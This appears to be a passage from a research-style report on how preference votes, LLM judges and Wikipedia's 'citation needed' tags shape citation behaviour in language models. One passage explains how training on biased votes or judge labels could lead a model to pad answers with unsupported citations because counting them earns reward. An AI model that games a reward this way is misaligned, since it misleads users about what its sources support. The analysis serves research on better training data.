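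Noisy voting cannot explain why general users seem to care more about the number of citations. Random votes pull coefficients towards zero, so if Search Arena's votes are noisier, the true coefficient is even larger than the estimated 0.209.

Expertise is the obvious explanation for the contrast, but other differences between the sites could also explain it. Every source on SciArena is a scientific paper, so a voter who knows the field may recognise a misplaced reference without opening it. Search Arena's sources are ordinary web pages, which few voters will have read. SciArena's figures also combine contradicting citations with irrelevant ones, and the researchers may have noticed the contradictions rather than the irrelevance. Nobody has had experts and general users vote on the same answers on a large scale, which would show how much the voters themselves matter.

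### Why the same votes can give a different answer

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (August 2026), Hou, Daumé and colleagues reanalysed 12,249 of SciArena's comparisons, leaving out ties and pairs in which either answer had no citations. They found that researchers preferred answers with fewer citations. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference in citation count lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase in the variety of its sources raised it by 1.8 points.

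This seems to contradict SciArena's small positive coefficient. The strength of the competing models doesn't fully explain the difference, since Zhao and colleagues had already accounted for it. But Hou and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, a regression that also lets effects differ between groups, such as pairs of models and fields of science. They estimated the effects of citation count, source variety, the age of the cited papers, answer length and content together. For content, they used software that compares meanings to estimate how much of each answer was missing from the other.

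Suppose voters care only about how many useful points an answer makes, and each point comes with one citation. An answer with nine points and nine citations will usually beat one with six of each. In an analysis of citations alone, citations will appear to win votes, although voters never considered them. After controlling for content, the coefficient for citations drops to zero, or becomes negative if voters also find extra markers slightly annoying.

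The measure of variety changes the meaning of the result further. Hou and colleagues use Shannon entropy:

$$C_D = \sum_{i} p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source $i$, and the sum covers every source that the answer cites. Consider three answers of the same length:

| Answer | Citations | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Cites four papers once each | 4 | 2 bits |
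| Cites four papers twice each | 8 | 2 bits |
| Cites eight papers once each | 8 | 3 bits |

The difference between the top two rows shows the effect of citation count when variety is held constant, so the drop of 3.5 points is largely a penalty for citing the same papers repeatedly. The answer in the bottom row has both more citations and more variety, which have opposite effects, so the drop doesn't imply that researchers would prefer four papers to eight.

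The estimate for variety is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 3.5 points. The penalty for citation count is clearer, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3 points. Content that the other answer lacked raised the chance of winning by 4.2 points, while length and the age of the cited papers had no significant effect. These results are correlational. Hou and colleagues also did not measure whether the citations supported the answers, so SciArena's finding about support has yet to be tested with these controls.

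The same analysis on ResearchQA, where people with or studying for doctorates compared answers to research questions, had only 169 suitable pairs. As before, answers gained points for variety (11.7) and lost points for citation count (6.5), though the interval for the loss almost reaches zero. Answers also lost 10.1 points when the citation numbers in the text did not match the reference list, an error that readers can spot without opening a source. Longer answers gained 21.4 points.

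All 169 pairs compare an answer from GPT-4.1 mini with one from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the analysis of the human votes does not control for which model wrote each answer. If one model is better and also cites more varied sources, some of its advantage will appear as a preference for variety, so ResearchQA is weak confirmation.

### Language models as judges

Because expert votes are expensive, many developers have a language model choose between answers. Hou and colleagues gave SciArena's pairs of answers to four such judges. Three were general models, and the fourth, Skywork-Critic-70B, was trained to judge answers and ranks first on a test of reward models for cited answers. None of them could open the sources. The table gives the change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, for an increase of one standard deviation. Figures in brackets are not significantly different from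 zero.

| Judge | More varied sources | More citations | Longer answer | More content of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | (−1.2) | +4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | (+1.4) | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | (−0.4) | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 | (0.0) | +9.2 |

All four judges favoured variety several times as strongly as people did. Skywork lacked the bias towards long answers, but it penalised extra citations by 12.8 points, which would cut an answer's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 37%. A developer who chose it for its ranking could train a model to cite much less often. But on ResearchQA's pairs, Skywork's penalty was only 2.3 points and not significant, so testing a judge on one dataset may not show how it will behave on another.

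The judges missed some problems that people noticed. None of them significantly penalised mismatches between the text and the reference list. Hou and colleagues also damaged the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and measured how much less often the judges chose that answer. Using wrong publication years or scrambling the words of the titles lowered the rate by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Future years lowered it less than wrong past years, though a future publication date is obviously false. Swapping the links so that each title led to a different paper lowered it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, even though this change would most hinder a reader trying to check a source.

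Zhao and colleagues measured how well model judges predict individual votes. The best, OpenAI's o3, picked the researcher's choice 65.1% of the time on 2,000 comparisons without ties. Newer models may do better, but overall agreement can't reveal a bias like Skywork's, because a judge can match most votes and still be wrong in the same direction whenever citations decide the vote.

### What a model would learn from each set of votes

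A preference of 55% to 45% may seem too small to matter, but training can amplify it. Because the best solution to the usual objective weights each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, two answers that were equally likely at first and differ only in one feature, with coefficient $\gamma$, end up with odds of

$$\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)} = e^{\gamma/\beta}$$

With β = 0.1, odds of 1.23 to 1 among voters become odds of $e^{2.09}$, or about 8 to 1, in the model's answers. The table shows this calculation for both sites, using a difference of one unit on each site's own scale.

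| What one answer has more of | Coefficient | Chance of winning the vote | Odds after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search Arena: citations | 0.209 | 55% | 8 to 1 |
| Search Arena: supporting citations | 0.285 | 57% | 17 to 1 |
| Search Arena: irrelevant citations | 0.273 | 57% | 15 to 1 |
| Search Arena: Wikipedia citations | −0.071 | 48% | 1 to 2 |
| SciArena: citations | 0.039 | 51% | 1.5 to 1 |
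| SciArena: supporting citations | 0.155 | 54% | 5 to 1 |
| SciArena: irrelevant or contradicting citations | −0.154 | 46% | 1 to 5 |

These odds are an upper estimate of the danger because they assume that training reaches the best solution, that nothing else differs between the answers, and that the reward model treats each feature as a cause of the vote. Real training usually stops earlier. A reward model could also learn that voters wanted a more thorough answer, in which case extra citations alone would not raise the reward. But Hou and colleagues note that a judge can come to rely on a feature that has no causal effect on human choices, and counting citations is easier than judging thoroughness.

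A model trained on Search Arena's votes would therefore learn to add citations with little regard for whether they support the text. Citation recall might rise because some of the added citations would be good, but citation precision might fall. The model would also cite Wikipedia less and blogs and social media more. If users rejected Wikipedia mainly for questions about current events, the model might still cite it less on questions that an encyclopedia answers well.

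A model trained on SciArena's votes would learn to prefer supporting citations and avoid bad ones, which should help precision. According to Hou and colleagues' analysis, it would also learn to spread its citations over more papers and cite each one less often, which could hurt recall. If five sentences in an answer depend on the same paper, ALCE requires a citation on each, but a reader may be content with one. If Skywork labelled the same pairs, the pressure to leave out citations would be several times stronger.

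### Collecting better votes

Choosing expert raters is the most direct remedy, and SciArena is the best evidence for it, although it can't separate the effect of expertise from that of the site's other features. But experts also take citations on trust. In interviews reported in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), reviewers of scientific papers tended to assume a citation was sound unless something made them suspicious. One called citation "something everyone implicitly agrees on".

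Giving raters access to the sources is not enough either. Search Arena's users could have opened the links. But when a source is a web page of several thousand words, raters first have to find the relevant passage, and many will vote without looking for it. Hou and colleagues suggest tools that show annotators the relevant passages to make checking easier. GopherCite did this by putting a quotation next to every claim.

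Collectors can also ask raters to mark whether each citation supports the answer before they vote. Suppose answer A has six supporting citations, and answer B has the same six plus four irrelevant ones. By Search Arena's coefficients, B should win more often. The marks would show the collector that B's extra citations don't support it, and the collector could then reject the vote or penalise B. The marks have to affect the training, though, as they did for GopherCite but not for WebGPT.

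Another option is to have people vote on pairs of answers that differ only in their citations, like the pairs SelfCite builds automatically. Length, tone and content then cannot influence the choice. Such votes are less natural and don't show how much people care about citations compared with the rest of the answer, but a developer who wants to improve citations may not need to know that.

Before training on existing votes or on labels from a language model, a collector can check them for unwanted effects with a regression like Hou and colleagues'. Instructing the model to avoid those effects may not work. When Hou and colleagues told their judges to ignore length, at least 97% of the decisions stayed the same. They recommend letting judges open the cited documents and giving them explicit criteria for citations.

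Nakano and colleagues worried about cherry-picking, but none of these measures would show what evidence an answer left out. Votes on whole answers also can't show which sentences made the voter want a source, so finding that out requires people to compare single sentences.

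## Wikipedia's "citation needed" tag and what training text keeps of it

For about twenty years, Wikipedia's editors have judged whether individual sentences need a source and have added a visible "citation needed" tag to many that lack one. Language models train on Wikipedia text, but whether they learn anything about citing from it depends on what the tags mean and whether they remain in the training text.

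### The rule and the tag

Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that a reliable published source exist for everything in an article. But it requires an inline citation, a footnote attached to the statement itself, only for quotations, material that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge, and contentious claims about people who are living or recently dead. For example, the statement that the Moon orbits the Earth doesn't need one. The editor who adds or restores a statement must supply the source.

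An editor who finds a statement without a required source can look for one, delete the statement, or add the "Citation needed" tag, which appears in superscript after the words in question. Anyone who can edit the article can add the tag, and there is no general deadline for answering it. According to Wikipedia's "citation needed" page, the tag is a request from one editor to another, and some tags stay for months or years. Other tags mark different problems. "Failed verification" means the cited source does not support the text, and "Who?" means the sentence refers to people without naming them.

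Editors are supposed to delete unsourced contentious claims about living people immediately, without tagging them. In a 2006 email that the policy quotes, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales complained that some editors were tagging random speculation instead of removing it. The worst claims therefore often disappear without a tag, and the tag tends to mark statements that an editor doubted, but not enough to delete.

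The tag also misses many unsourced claims. About 350,000 English articles had at least one tag in February 2019, but *Can machine learning uncover Wikipedia's missing "citation needed" tags?* (Redi, Morgan and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that one in four English articles had no references at all. The policy suggests a single banner for such articles, since tagging every sentence would be impractical.

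*Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Trokhymovych and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of tagged articles had passed 550,000 by September 2025. This doesn't mean that sourcing got worse, because the number of tags also depends on how many editors look for gaps and how quickly others fill them. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues, 2023) used a classifier to estimate the share of sentences needing a citation that lacked one, and found that it fell by 20 percentage points between 2010 and 2020.

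### Why editors ask for a source

In *Citation Needed*, Redi, Morgan and colleagues (2019) set out to list the reasons for citing. The tag has an optional field for a reason, so they started with the text of more than 200,000 of these fields. This didn't work, because editors also used the field for dates, broken links and general remarks. They then read the citation rules of the English, French and Italian Wikipedias and condensed them into 28 rules.

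Next, they showed 36 editors some featured articles, the class that Wikipedia's editors rate highest, with the citation markers removed. The editors decided whether highlighted sentences needed a citation and explained why in their own words. From the rules and these explanations, the researchers drew up eight reasons for citing and five against:

| Reasons to cite | Reasons not to cite |
|---|---|
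| Direct quotation or close paraphrase | Common knowledge |
| Statistics or data | In the lead section, with a source further down |
| Surprising or controversial claim | Plot of the book or film that the article is about |
| Somebody's opinion | Source already given elsewhere in the article |
| Somebody's private life | Other |
| Technical or scientific claim | |
| Historical fact that is not common knowledge | |
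| Other | |

Some reasons for omitting a citation depend on the rest of the article. An article on Berlin can give the city's population without a footnote in the lead section but need one in the body. A chatbot's answer is usually too short to have a fully sourced body that supports its opening.

The researchers then asked 35 English-language editors to choose reasons from the list. For roughly 80% of the sentences they wanted cited, the editors chose historical fact, direct quotation or scientific fact. These were also the three most common reasons when paid crowdworkers labelled 4,000 cited sentences, although the paper's introduction lists statistics instead of scientific facts. The crowdworkers only had to say why a sentence needed a source, because Redi and colleagues thought that deciding whether it needed one took knowledge of Wikipedia's rules.

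Historical facts could have the largest share because encyclopedia articles contain so many of them, even if editors were equally strict about every kind of claim. The shares therefore don't show that historical claims need a source more than statistics do. A fair comparison would also count the sentences of each kind that editors were willing to leave uncited.

### How much a classifier can predict

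Redi and colleagues built a small neural network to predict which sentences in featured articles had a footnote, using the words of each sentence and the title of its section. They collected 20,000 sentences, half of them with a footnote, then trained the network on 10,000 and tested it on the other 10,000. Its average F1, a combination of precision and recall, was 0.904. Individual editors who judged sentences from featured articles scored 0.766.

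The editors lost points mainly by asking for citations where the article had none. They were judging unfamiliar articles in a tool that encouraged quick decisions, whereas the footnotes in a featured article result from long discussion among many people. But the test counts any departure from the published article as an error, so some editors may have lost points just for being stricter.

The network's score also overstates its ability. Its examples of uncited sentences came only from paragraphs with no citations, and in featured articles many such paragraphs are probably in the lead section. Being in the lead had a correlation of −0.62 with having a citation, while the correlation was only 0.11 for the most informative words, such as "say". The network may therefore have learned more about where sentences appeared than about what they claimed.

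A later test supports this reading. In 2026, Baigutanova and colleagues drew uncited sentences from featured articles without that restriction. The older network classified only 59% of the English sentences correctly, where guessing would get 50%, and its F1 was 0.49. The articles had also changed in the meantime, so the choice of sentences may not explain the whole drop.

Their own classifier, a small multilingual model called DistilBERT that they fine-tuned on 100,000 sentences in five languages, did better. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a random cited sentence above a random uncited one, which is 0.5 for guessing. It scored about 0.65 when given only the sentence. Adding the language, the section title and the sentences on either side raised the score by 0.111, to 0.765. Four Llama 3 and Mistral models from 2024, given the same context but not fine-tuned, scored between 0.557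 and 0.619. Current models may well do better.

Context helps partly because one footnote can cover several sentences and partly because editors follow local customs. In most of the ten languages, the typical featured article has citations on 40% to 57% of its sentences. In German the figure is 23%, because editors often list the literature at the end, though German readers presumably want evidence as much as other readers do.

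The 2019 network also did not generalize to other kinds of text. On sentences from British and American political debates, it labelled most claims as needing no citation, including ones that fact-checkers wanted to check.

### Three million tagged sentences

A "citation needed" tag shows that somebody wanted a source and didn't find one. For *WikiSQE* (2024), Ando, Sekine and Komachi collected about 3.4 million tagged sentences from the entire revision history of English Wikipedia up to March 2019, including sentences whose tags editors have since removed. The collection covers 153 kinds of tag, but 69% of the sentences had "Citation needed". One of these gives 1 August 1919 as the date when the term "kendo" was coined in Japan.

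The researchers fine-tuned classifiers to recognise each of the 20 most common tags from the sentence alone. Each test used 500 sentences that had originally carried the tag and 500 that had carried no tags, after software had deleted all tags and citation markers. The researchers also asked crowdworkers and GPT-4 to pick the tagged sentence from a pair. The table gives percentages for five of the tags.

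| Tag | Classifier, F1 | Classifier, accuracy | Crowdworkers, pairs | GPT-4, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation needed | 70.0 | 69.5 | 75.5 | 67.0 |
| Dubious | 75.6 | 74.0 | 65.5 | 73.0 |
| When? | 87.4 | 87.0 | 71.8 | 64.0 |
| Who? | 88.7 | 88.4 | 69.1 | 81.0 |
| Sic | 92.9 | 92.7 | 73.4 | 83.0 |

"Citation needed" had the lowest F1 of all 20 tags. "Sic" marks an error that the article has copied exactly from its source, so the classifier can find the misspelling in the sentence. "When?" usually follows a vague phrase such as "over the last thirty years". But no word in the kendo sentence shows that its source is missing.

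An F1 of 70.0 is also only 3.3 points above the 66.7 that a classifier would get by flagging every sentence in this test, with 50% precision and 100% recall. The accuracy is easier to interpret. It is 69.5%, against 50% for guessing, so the sentence alone gives a real but modest clue.

This was the only tag in the experiment on which people beat the classifier, but they had the easier task of choosing between two sentences. A judge who is unsure about both can still choose the right one. In the 2026 test by Baigutanova and colleagues, a classifier that labelled 69.2% of single sentences correctly would have picked the right sentence from 76.5% of pairs, about as often as the crowdworkers did here. The crowdworkers' figure also rests on only ten pairs, which ten people each judged.

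Much of the difficulty may come from the labels. Some of the untagged sentences had footnotes, which the software deleted. Suppose two articles give the same date for the word "kendo", one with a footnote and the other with a tag. Once the markers are gone, the sentences are identical, but one counts as tagged and the other as untagged, so no classifier can get both right. The test separates sentences that lack a source from all others, including those that needed a source and got one, so it probably understates how well a sentence's wording shows that it needs a source.

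The tag is very rare in real articles. Ando and colleagues put it at 0.02% of sentences, or two in 10,000. In 10,000 sentences, a classifier that correctly classifies 70% of tagged sentences and 70% of untagged ones would find one or two of the tagged sentences and flag about 3,000 others. Many of those 3,000 might also deserve a source, since editors have never checked most untagged sentences for one.

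### What survives in training text

Wikipedia stores its articles in a markup language called wikitext. Footnotes are usually written inside "ref" tags or double curly brackets, and *Wikipedia Citations* (2020) found 29.3 million footnotes in these forms in the English edition of May 2020. The "citation needed" tag is also a template in double curly brackets. Wikipedia's software converts the wikitext into a web page, which shows each footnote as a number in brackets and each "citation needed" template as those words. Developers can get the wikitext from Wikipedia's downloadable files (known as dumps) or the web pages from a crawl of the web.

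Pipelines that start from Wikipedia dumps usually strip the markup. *Time Machine GPT* (2024) lists references among the items its cleaning removes. *Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora* (2026) describes several rounds of deletion that leave only plain text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a large collection of openly licensed text, converts its Wikipedia dump to plain text. Converting to plain text normally removes templates, including the "citation needed" tag, though this depends on the tool and its settings.

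*BloombergGPT* (2023), however, which describes a language model for finance, reports that its Wikipedia text averaged only 3.06 characters per token and takes this as a sign that a lot of markup was still in it. That model may therefore have seen footnotes and tags in their raw form. *The Common Pile* also includes talk pages, where editors discuss changes to an article. Their arguments about sources are in ordinary words, so they remain when the markup is removed.

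Choosing which articles to include can also remove tags. WikiText, an early training set from *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (2016), used only the 28,595 articles that editors had rated Good or Featured, which should have few unresolved tags.

Web crawls are harder to judge. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced C4, a widely used collection of web text. C4 kept only lines that ended in a full stop or similar punctuation, and dropped every page with a curly bracket, which excludes raw wikitext. The paper's 2020 edition adds that the software deleted markers such as "[1]" and "[citation needed]" from Wikipedia pages. Without that step, the punctuation rule would have discarded any paragraph that ended in a marker, because Wikipedia puts the marker after the full stop.

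Other crawls rely on an extractor, a program that pulls the main text out of a web page. Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, reports that among the best-known collections, The Pile and Nemotron-CC used jusText, FineWeb used trafilatura, and DCLM used resiliparse. Developers chose these extractors for reasons such as speed and the amount of good text they yielded, and no collection's documentation records how much structural markup the extractor kept. Freeburg measured headings and lists, so the results don't show what happened to footnotes. But "citation needed" is visible text on the page, so an extractor may well keep it unless it has a rule to remove it.

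A model can also be trained on more than one version of the same article. *BloombergGPT* notes that both C4 and The Pile contain old copies of Wikipedia, and its developers added a newer one. The same sentence may have a footnote in one copy, a "citation needed" tag in another that was made before somebody found the source, and neither in a third.

Few of these collections keep the sources with the article. *MegaWika 2* (2025) downloads the web pages that Wikipedia articles cite, but many of the downloads were error messages or advertisements.

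### Wording, sentences and footnotes

A model could learn the wording of the tag, the kind of sentence editors attach it to, or where they put footnotes. It can learn one of these without the others.

A model can easily learn the phrase "citation needed", which is a common joke online and also appears on talk pages and in articles about Wikipedia. Being able to write it in the right style doesn't necessarily mean the model has learned which statements need a source.

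A model can learn directly which kinds of sentence get the tag only if the pretraining text keeps the two together. It then learns a little each time it has to predict the tag after a sentence. Such examples are rare, at two sentences in 10,000, even before a pipeline strips them. But a model can also learn from Wikipedia's policies, which require a source for quotations and disputed claims.

This makes it hard to explain why language models choose tagged sentences more often than people do, as Ando and Harada found. The models may have learned from the tags or from the written policies, or they may respond to something tagged sentences have in common, such as exact dates. Pretraining two models on the same articles, one with the tags and one without, would show how much the tags themselves contribute.

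Where footnotes survive in the training text, they give a model far more examples of citation than the tags do. To match the 29.3 million citations in the 2020 count, each of the 550,000 tagged articles would need about 53 tags. But the model also learns Wikipedia's layout from the footnotes. If it followed that layout closely in a chat, it would leave its opening summary uncited, and the user may read only that part. Where pipelines delete the footnotes, the model sees many pages of confident statements with no source, which may be one reason pretrained models cite so little.

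Even perfectly predicted tags would be a poor guide to what readers want to check, because a tag marks a missing source in one article at one time. If an editor finds a reference for the kendo date, the tag will go, but the date will be just as hard to believe wherever it appears without a source. The maximum dose in an article about a common medicine might have a footnote from the start and so never get a tag, though a patient would probably want a source for it more than for anything else on the page.

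## Which sentences people and models think need a source

"Citation needed" tags are a poor guide to what readers want to check, so Ando and Harada showed people two sentences from Wikipedia and asked which one should get a citation. They gave eleven language models the same choice. Most of the models agreed with people about 60% of the time, and all but the smallest chose sentences tagged "citation needed" more often than people did. Ando and Harada attribute this difference to Wikipedia text in the models' training data, but their experiment doesn't rule out other explanations.

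### Pairs of faulty sentences

The sentences came from WikiSQE, the collection of tagged Wikipedia sentences described in the previous section. Ando and Harada chose 19 of its tags and sorted them into eight groups. They list 17 of the tags by name:

| Group | Tags |
|---|---|
| Missing information | Who?, When?, Which?, Where? |
| Sic | Sic |
| Doubt | Dubious, Disputed |
| Vague | Vague, Weasel words, Ambiguous |
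| Point of view | Neutrality disputed, Unbalanced opinion? |
| Medical | Medical citation needed |
| Jargon | Jargon, Expand acronym |
| Unclear | Clarification needed, Incomprehensible |

They drew 750 sentences from each group and made 3,000 pairs, each with sentences from two different groups. They had 402 people judge the pairs, with one person for each pair. They then removed 404 pairs in which at least one item was not a proper sentence. This left 2,596 pairs, or about 93 for each of the 28 combinations of two groups.

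Each batch contained two repeated pairs, and the researchers kept only batches in which the person made the same choice both times for each pair. Someone answering at random would pass this check about a quarter of the time. The check also doesn't measure whether people agree with each other.

Because every sentence had a tag, people never compared a faulty sentence with an ordinary one. One example from Ando and colleagues, tagged "Who?", states that many analysts find Google more "corporate" as it grows. Another, tagged "Sic", credits a singer with a song whose title contains a misspelling. A person who saw these two together would have to decide which one needed a source more, although the first mainly needs the analysts' names and the second may need no change.

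### What people chose

Each figure in the table is the percentage of pairs in which people chose the sentence from the group on the left over the one from the group at the top. The last column averages a group's results against all seven others, including the three not shown.

| | Medical | Unclear | Jargon | Missing information | Vague | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | – | 66.3 | 57.3 | 61.5 | 75.9 | 62.8 |
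| Unclear | 33.7 | – | 46.5 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 51.5 |
| Jargon | 42.7 | 53.5 | – | 51.1 | 56.2 | 50.6 |
| Missing information | 38.5 | 42.0 | 48.9 | – | 43.1 | 46.7 |
| Vague | 24.1 | 41.2 | 43.8 | 56.9 | – | 43.8 |

People chose medical sentences more often than sentences from any other group. The margin was widest against vague sentences, where people chose the medical sentence 75.9% of the time. This makes sense, since a false medical claim can do real harm.

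The other groups hardly differ. Each figure comes from about 93 pairs, so chance alone can easily move it by 10 points in either direction. None of the 21 combinations without medical sentences is more than nine points from an even split, and together they vary about as much as coin flips would. These results are too weak to confirm Ando and Harada's suggestion that people want a citation as an "anchor of meaning" for sentences that are technical or hard to understand, though it may be true.

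People may still have had good reasons for their choices in those pairs. Most of the groups describe faults in wording, while people may have responded to what a sentence claims. For example, they chose sentences containing a number 61.9% of the time.

### How often the models agreed

The agreement rate is the share of pairs in which a model picks the same sentence as the person who judged that pair. The selection rate is how often an evaluator chooses sentences of a given kind. All figures are percentages. "Tagged" means that Wikipedia's editors had marked the sentence as needing a citation.

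| Evaluator | Agreement | Tagged | With a number | With a person's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 58.7 | 61.9 | 51.7 |
| DeepSeek | 62.7 | 73.5 | 57.3 | 42.9 |
| Qwen Max | 62.4 | 68.6 | 59.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama 70B | 61.6 | 74.8 | 57.7 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.5 | 70.1 | 61.0 | 51.2 |
| GPT-5 | 61.2 | 68.6 | 61.6 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.6 | 70.0 | 55.8 | 42.5 |
| Mistral Large | 59.6 | 61.2 | 56.7 | 45.4 |
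| Mistral Small | 57.3 | 64.5 | 48.0 | 43.9 |
| Command R+ | 56.5 | 60.4 | 57.6 | 50.2 |
| Llama 3B | 56.3 | 66.1 | 55.3 | 45.2 |
| Llama 1B | 50.0 | 52.9 | 49.7 | 49.7 |

Llama 1B did no better than guessing, and agreement rose with size among the three Llama models. Each agreement rate has a margin of error of about two points, so the order of the top five means little. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones may do better.

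Agreement was usually highest on pairs that included a medical sentence, reaching 67.1% for DeepSeek. Ando and Harada conclude that models are relatively good at recognising that medical claims need a source. But always choosing the medical sentence would match people's choices on about 62.8% of these pairs, which is better than five of the eleven models.

DeepSeek's agreement with people on the remaining three quarters of the pairs works out at about 61%. If people had chosen at random there, no model could have done reliably better than 50%, so their choices must follow some pattern that the tag groups don't capture.

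### How high agreement could go

An agreement rate of 62.7% may be close to the best any model could achieve, because people differ in what they want a source for and a model can't predict which person will judge a given pair.

Ando and Harada's data have only one judgement per pair, so they can't show how close DeepSeek is to the best possible agreement with people. If people split 65 to 35 on every pair of sentences, a model that always picked the majority's choice would agree with a randomly chosen person 65% of the time, and DeepSeek would be close to that limit. Two people would agree with each other only 54.5% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²). If people instead split 90 to 10, the best possible model would reach 90%, and DeepSeek would be far behind.

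Collecting several judgements per pair would help show how accurate a model could be. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had five professional designers compare each set of AI-generated graphic designs, and used their judgements to calculate a ceiling of 74.1% for a single rater. Their trained model was 61.1% accurate. This is similar to the agreement rates for citations, but the ceiling shows that it is a little under half of the way from guessing to the best possible score.

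We can't simply apply a ceiling from another task to this one. In Search Arena, for example, experts agreed with users 68% of the time, but they were judging whole answers. The missing ceiling also matters for the DPO experiment in the next section, because DPO treats each person's choice as correct.

### Tagged sentences, numbers and names

Ando and Harada report differences in selection rate as relative changes, which look larger than differences in percentage points. For each kind of sentence, the table gives both figures for the model whose selection rate differs most from people's.

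| Kind of sentence | People | Model | Difference in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged | 58.7% | Llama 70B, 74.8% | +16.1 | +27.4% |
| With a number | 61.9% | Mistral Small, 48.0% | −13.9 | −22.6% |
| With a person's name | 51.7% | Llama 70B, 41.3% | −10.4 | −20.1% |

The introduction to Ando and Harada's paper swaps two of the figures on tagged sentences. It gives the largest excess as 19.5% for open models and 27.4% for closed ones, but in the results the 27.4% is for Llama 70B, an open model, and the 19.5% is for Claude, a closed one.

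The gap for numbers is the easiest to interpret, because people clearly favour citing sentences with numbers. A wrong date or dose is also a specific error that a reader can check against a source. GPT-5 and Claude were within a point of the human rate, so not all language models show the gap.

The result for names is weaker. Ando and Harada say people typically demand citations for names, as they do for numbers, but people chose sentences with names only 51.7% of the time, which is close to no preference. Most of the models tended not to choose such sentences, which might be a problem for claims about living people, where Wikipedia's rules are strictest.

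These three gaps are also connected, because in a forced choice, choosing one kind of sentence more often means choosing others less often. If medical sentences mention fewer people than the rest, a model that strongly prefers medical sentences will have a low rate for names, even if names themselves don't make it less likely to choose a sentence. Llama 70B has the highest rate for tagged sentences and the lowest for names, which fits this explanation. Claude is an exception, since it chose tagged sentences 70.1% of the time and still matched people on names.

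Models that chose tagged sentences more often tended to agree more with people, with a correlation of 0.73 when Llama 1B is left out. Ando and Harada claim the opposite, that choosing tagged sentences too often makes models agree less with people. Command R+ came closest to the human rate for tagged sentences, but its agreement was among the lowest.

A model can agree with people more often by favouring medical sentences more than they do. People chose the medical sentence 62.8% of the time. A model that chose medical sentences at the same rate, but at random, would agree with people on only 53% of those pairs, while one that always chose the medical sentence would agree on 62.8%. However, the correlation doesn't show that favouring tagged sentences improves agreement, because more capable models may both favour those sentences more and agree with people more often.

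### Did the models learn this from Wikipedia?

Ando and Harada argue that "Citation needed" is one of the most common tags on Wikipedia, so it probably appears often in training text. A model would then learn to associate certain sentences with needing a citation. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

One problem is that Ando and Harada include "Medical citation needed" in the tagged group. The plain "Citation needed" tag is not among the 17 tags they list. Sentences with the plain tag presumably entered the data because they also had another tag, since WikiSQE can list a sentence under more than one. A model that was especially likely to mark medical claims as needing sources would therefore choose many tagged sentences, even if it had never seen a tag.

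The human results suggest that medical sentences make up much of the tagged group. People chose medical sentences 62.8% of the time and all others 48.2% of the time on average. If the non-medical tagged sentences were typical of other non-medical sentences, about 72% of the tagged group would have to be medical to produce its reported rate of 58.7%. This estimate is rough because the non-medical tagged sentences may not be typical. Ando and Harada could settle this by reporting each model's selection rate for medical and non-medical tagged sentences separately.

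It is also unclear whether the sentences still contained the tags. Ando and colleagues released WikiSQE in two versions, one with the tags and one without, and Ando and Harada don't specify which they used. If the models were given text that included "medical citation needed", the tag may have led them to choose those sentences. People probably didn't see it, since they chose those sentences only 58.7% of the time. Nothing in the paper suggests that the models were given different text from the people, but the paper doesn't rule it out.

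Another possible explanation is that people's choices are noisier than a model's. The human rate combines the choices of 402 people with different priorities and levels of care, which pulls it towards 50%. A model with the same average preference but more consistent choices would have a higher rate. For noise alone to explain Llama 70B's 74.8%, about two thirds of the human choices would have to be random, which seems too many. Noise also can't explain why the same model chose sentences with numbers less often than people did, because more consistent choices would have raised that rate too.

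Noise in the models' answers could explain part of the gap for numbers. Ando and Harada sampled the answers at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves some randomness in the choice. They also dismiss some models' tendency to favour the first option, because the preferred sentence varied in position. Varying the position keeps this bias from helping a model, but the bias still pulls the model's agreement and selection rates towards 50%. Mistral Small's 48.0% for numbers could therefore reflect a weak ability to compare the sentences more than a lack of preference for citing numbers.

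If the models had learned Wikipedia's citation habits, they should also favour sentences with numbers. According to Ando and colleagues, editors often add the "Citation needed" tag to sentences that give a specific date, time or place. Footnotes follow a similar pattern. Quaremba, Rechkemmer and colleagues (2026) collected sentences from featured articles in 18 languages for *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages*. In English, 39.3% of the sentences with a citation contained a number, compared with 16.8% of those without. If we drew one cited and one uncited sentence at random and only one contained a number, the cited sentence would be the one with the number about 76% of the time.

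Most of the models in Ando and Harada's test chose sentences with numbers more than half the time, but all of them did so less often than people. Wikipedia's influence could strengthen the models' preference for tagged sentences, but it would not by itself explain why their preference for sentences with numbers is weaker than people's.

Models' judgments partly match Wikipedia's practice. When Quaremba and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash whether individual English sentences needed a citation, the models were right 75% to 82% of the time, depending on the prompt. However, the uncited sentences in this test were unusual, making up only about 2% of the English sentences collected. One example, about how the scientists in *Avatar* explore Pandora, needs no footnote because the film is the source. A model could recognise many such sentences without learning anything from tags.

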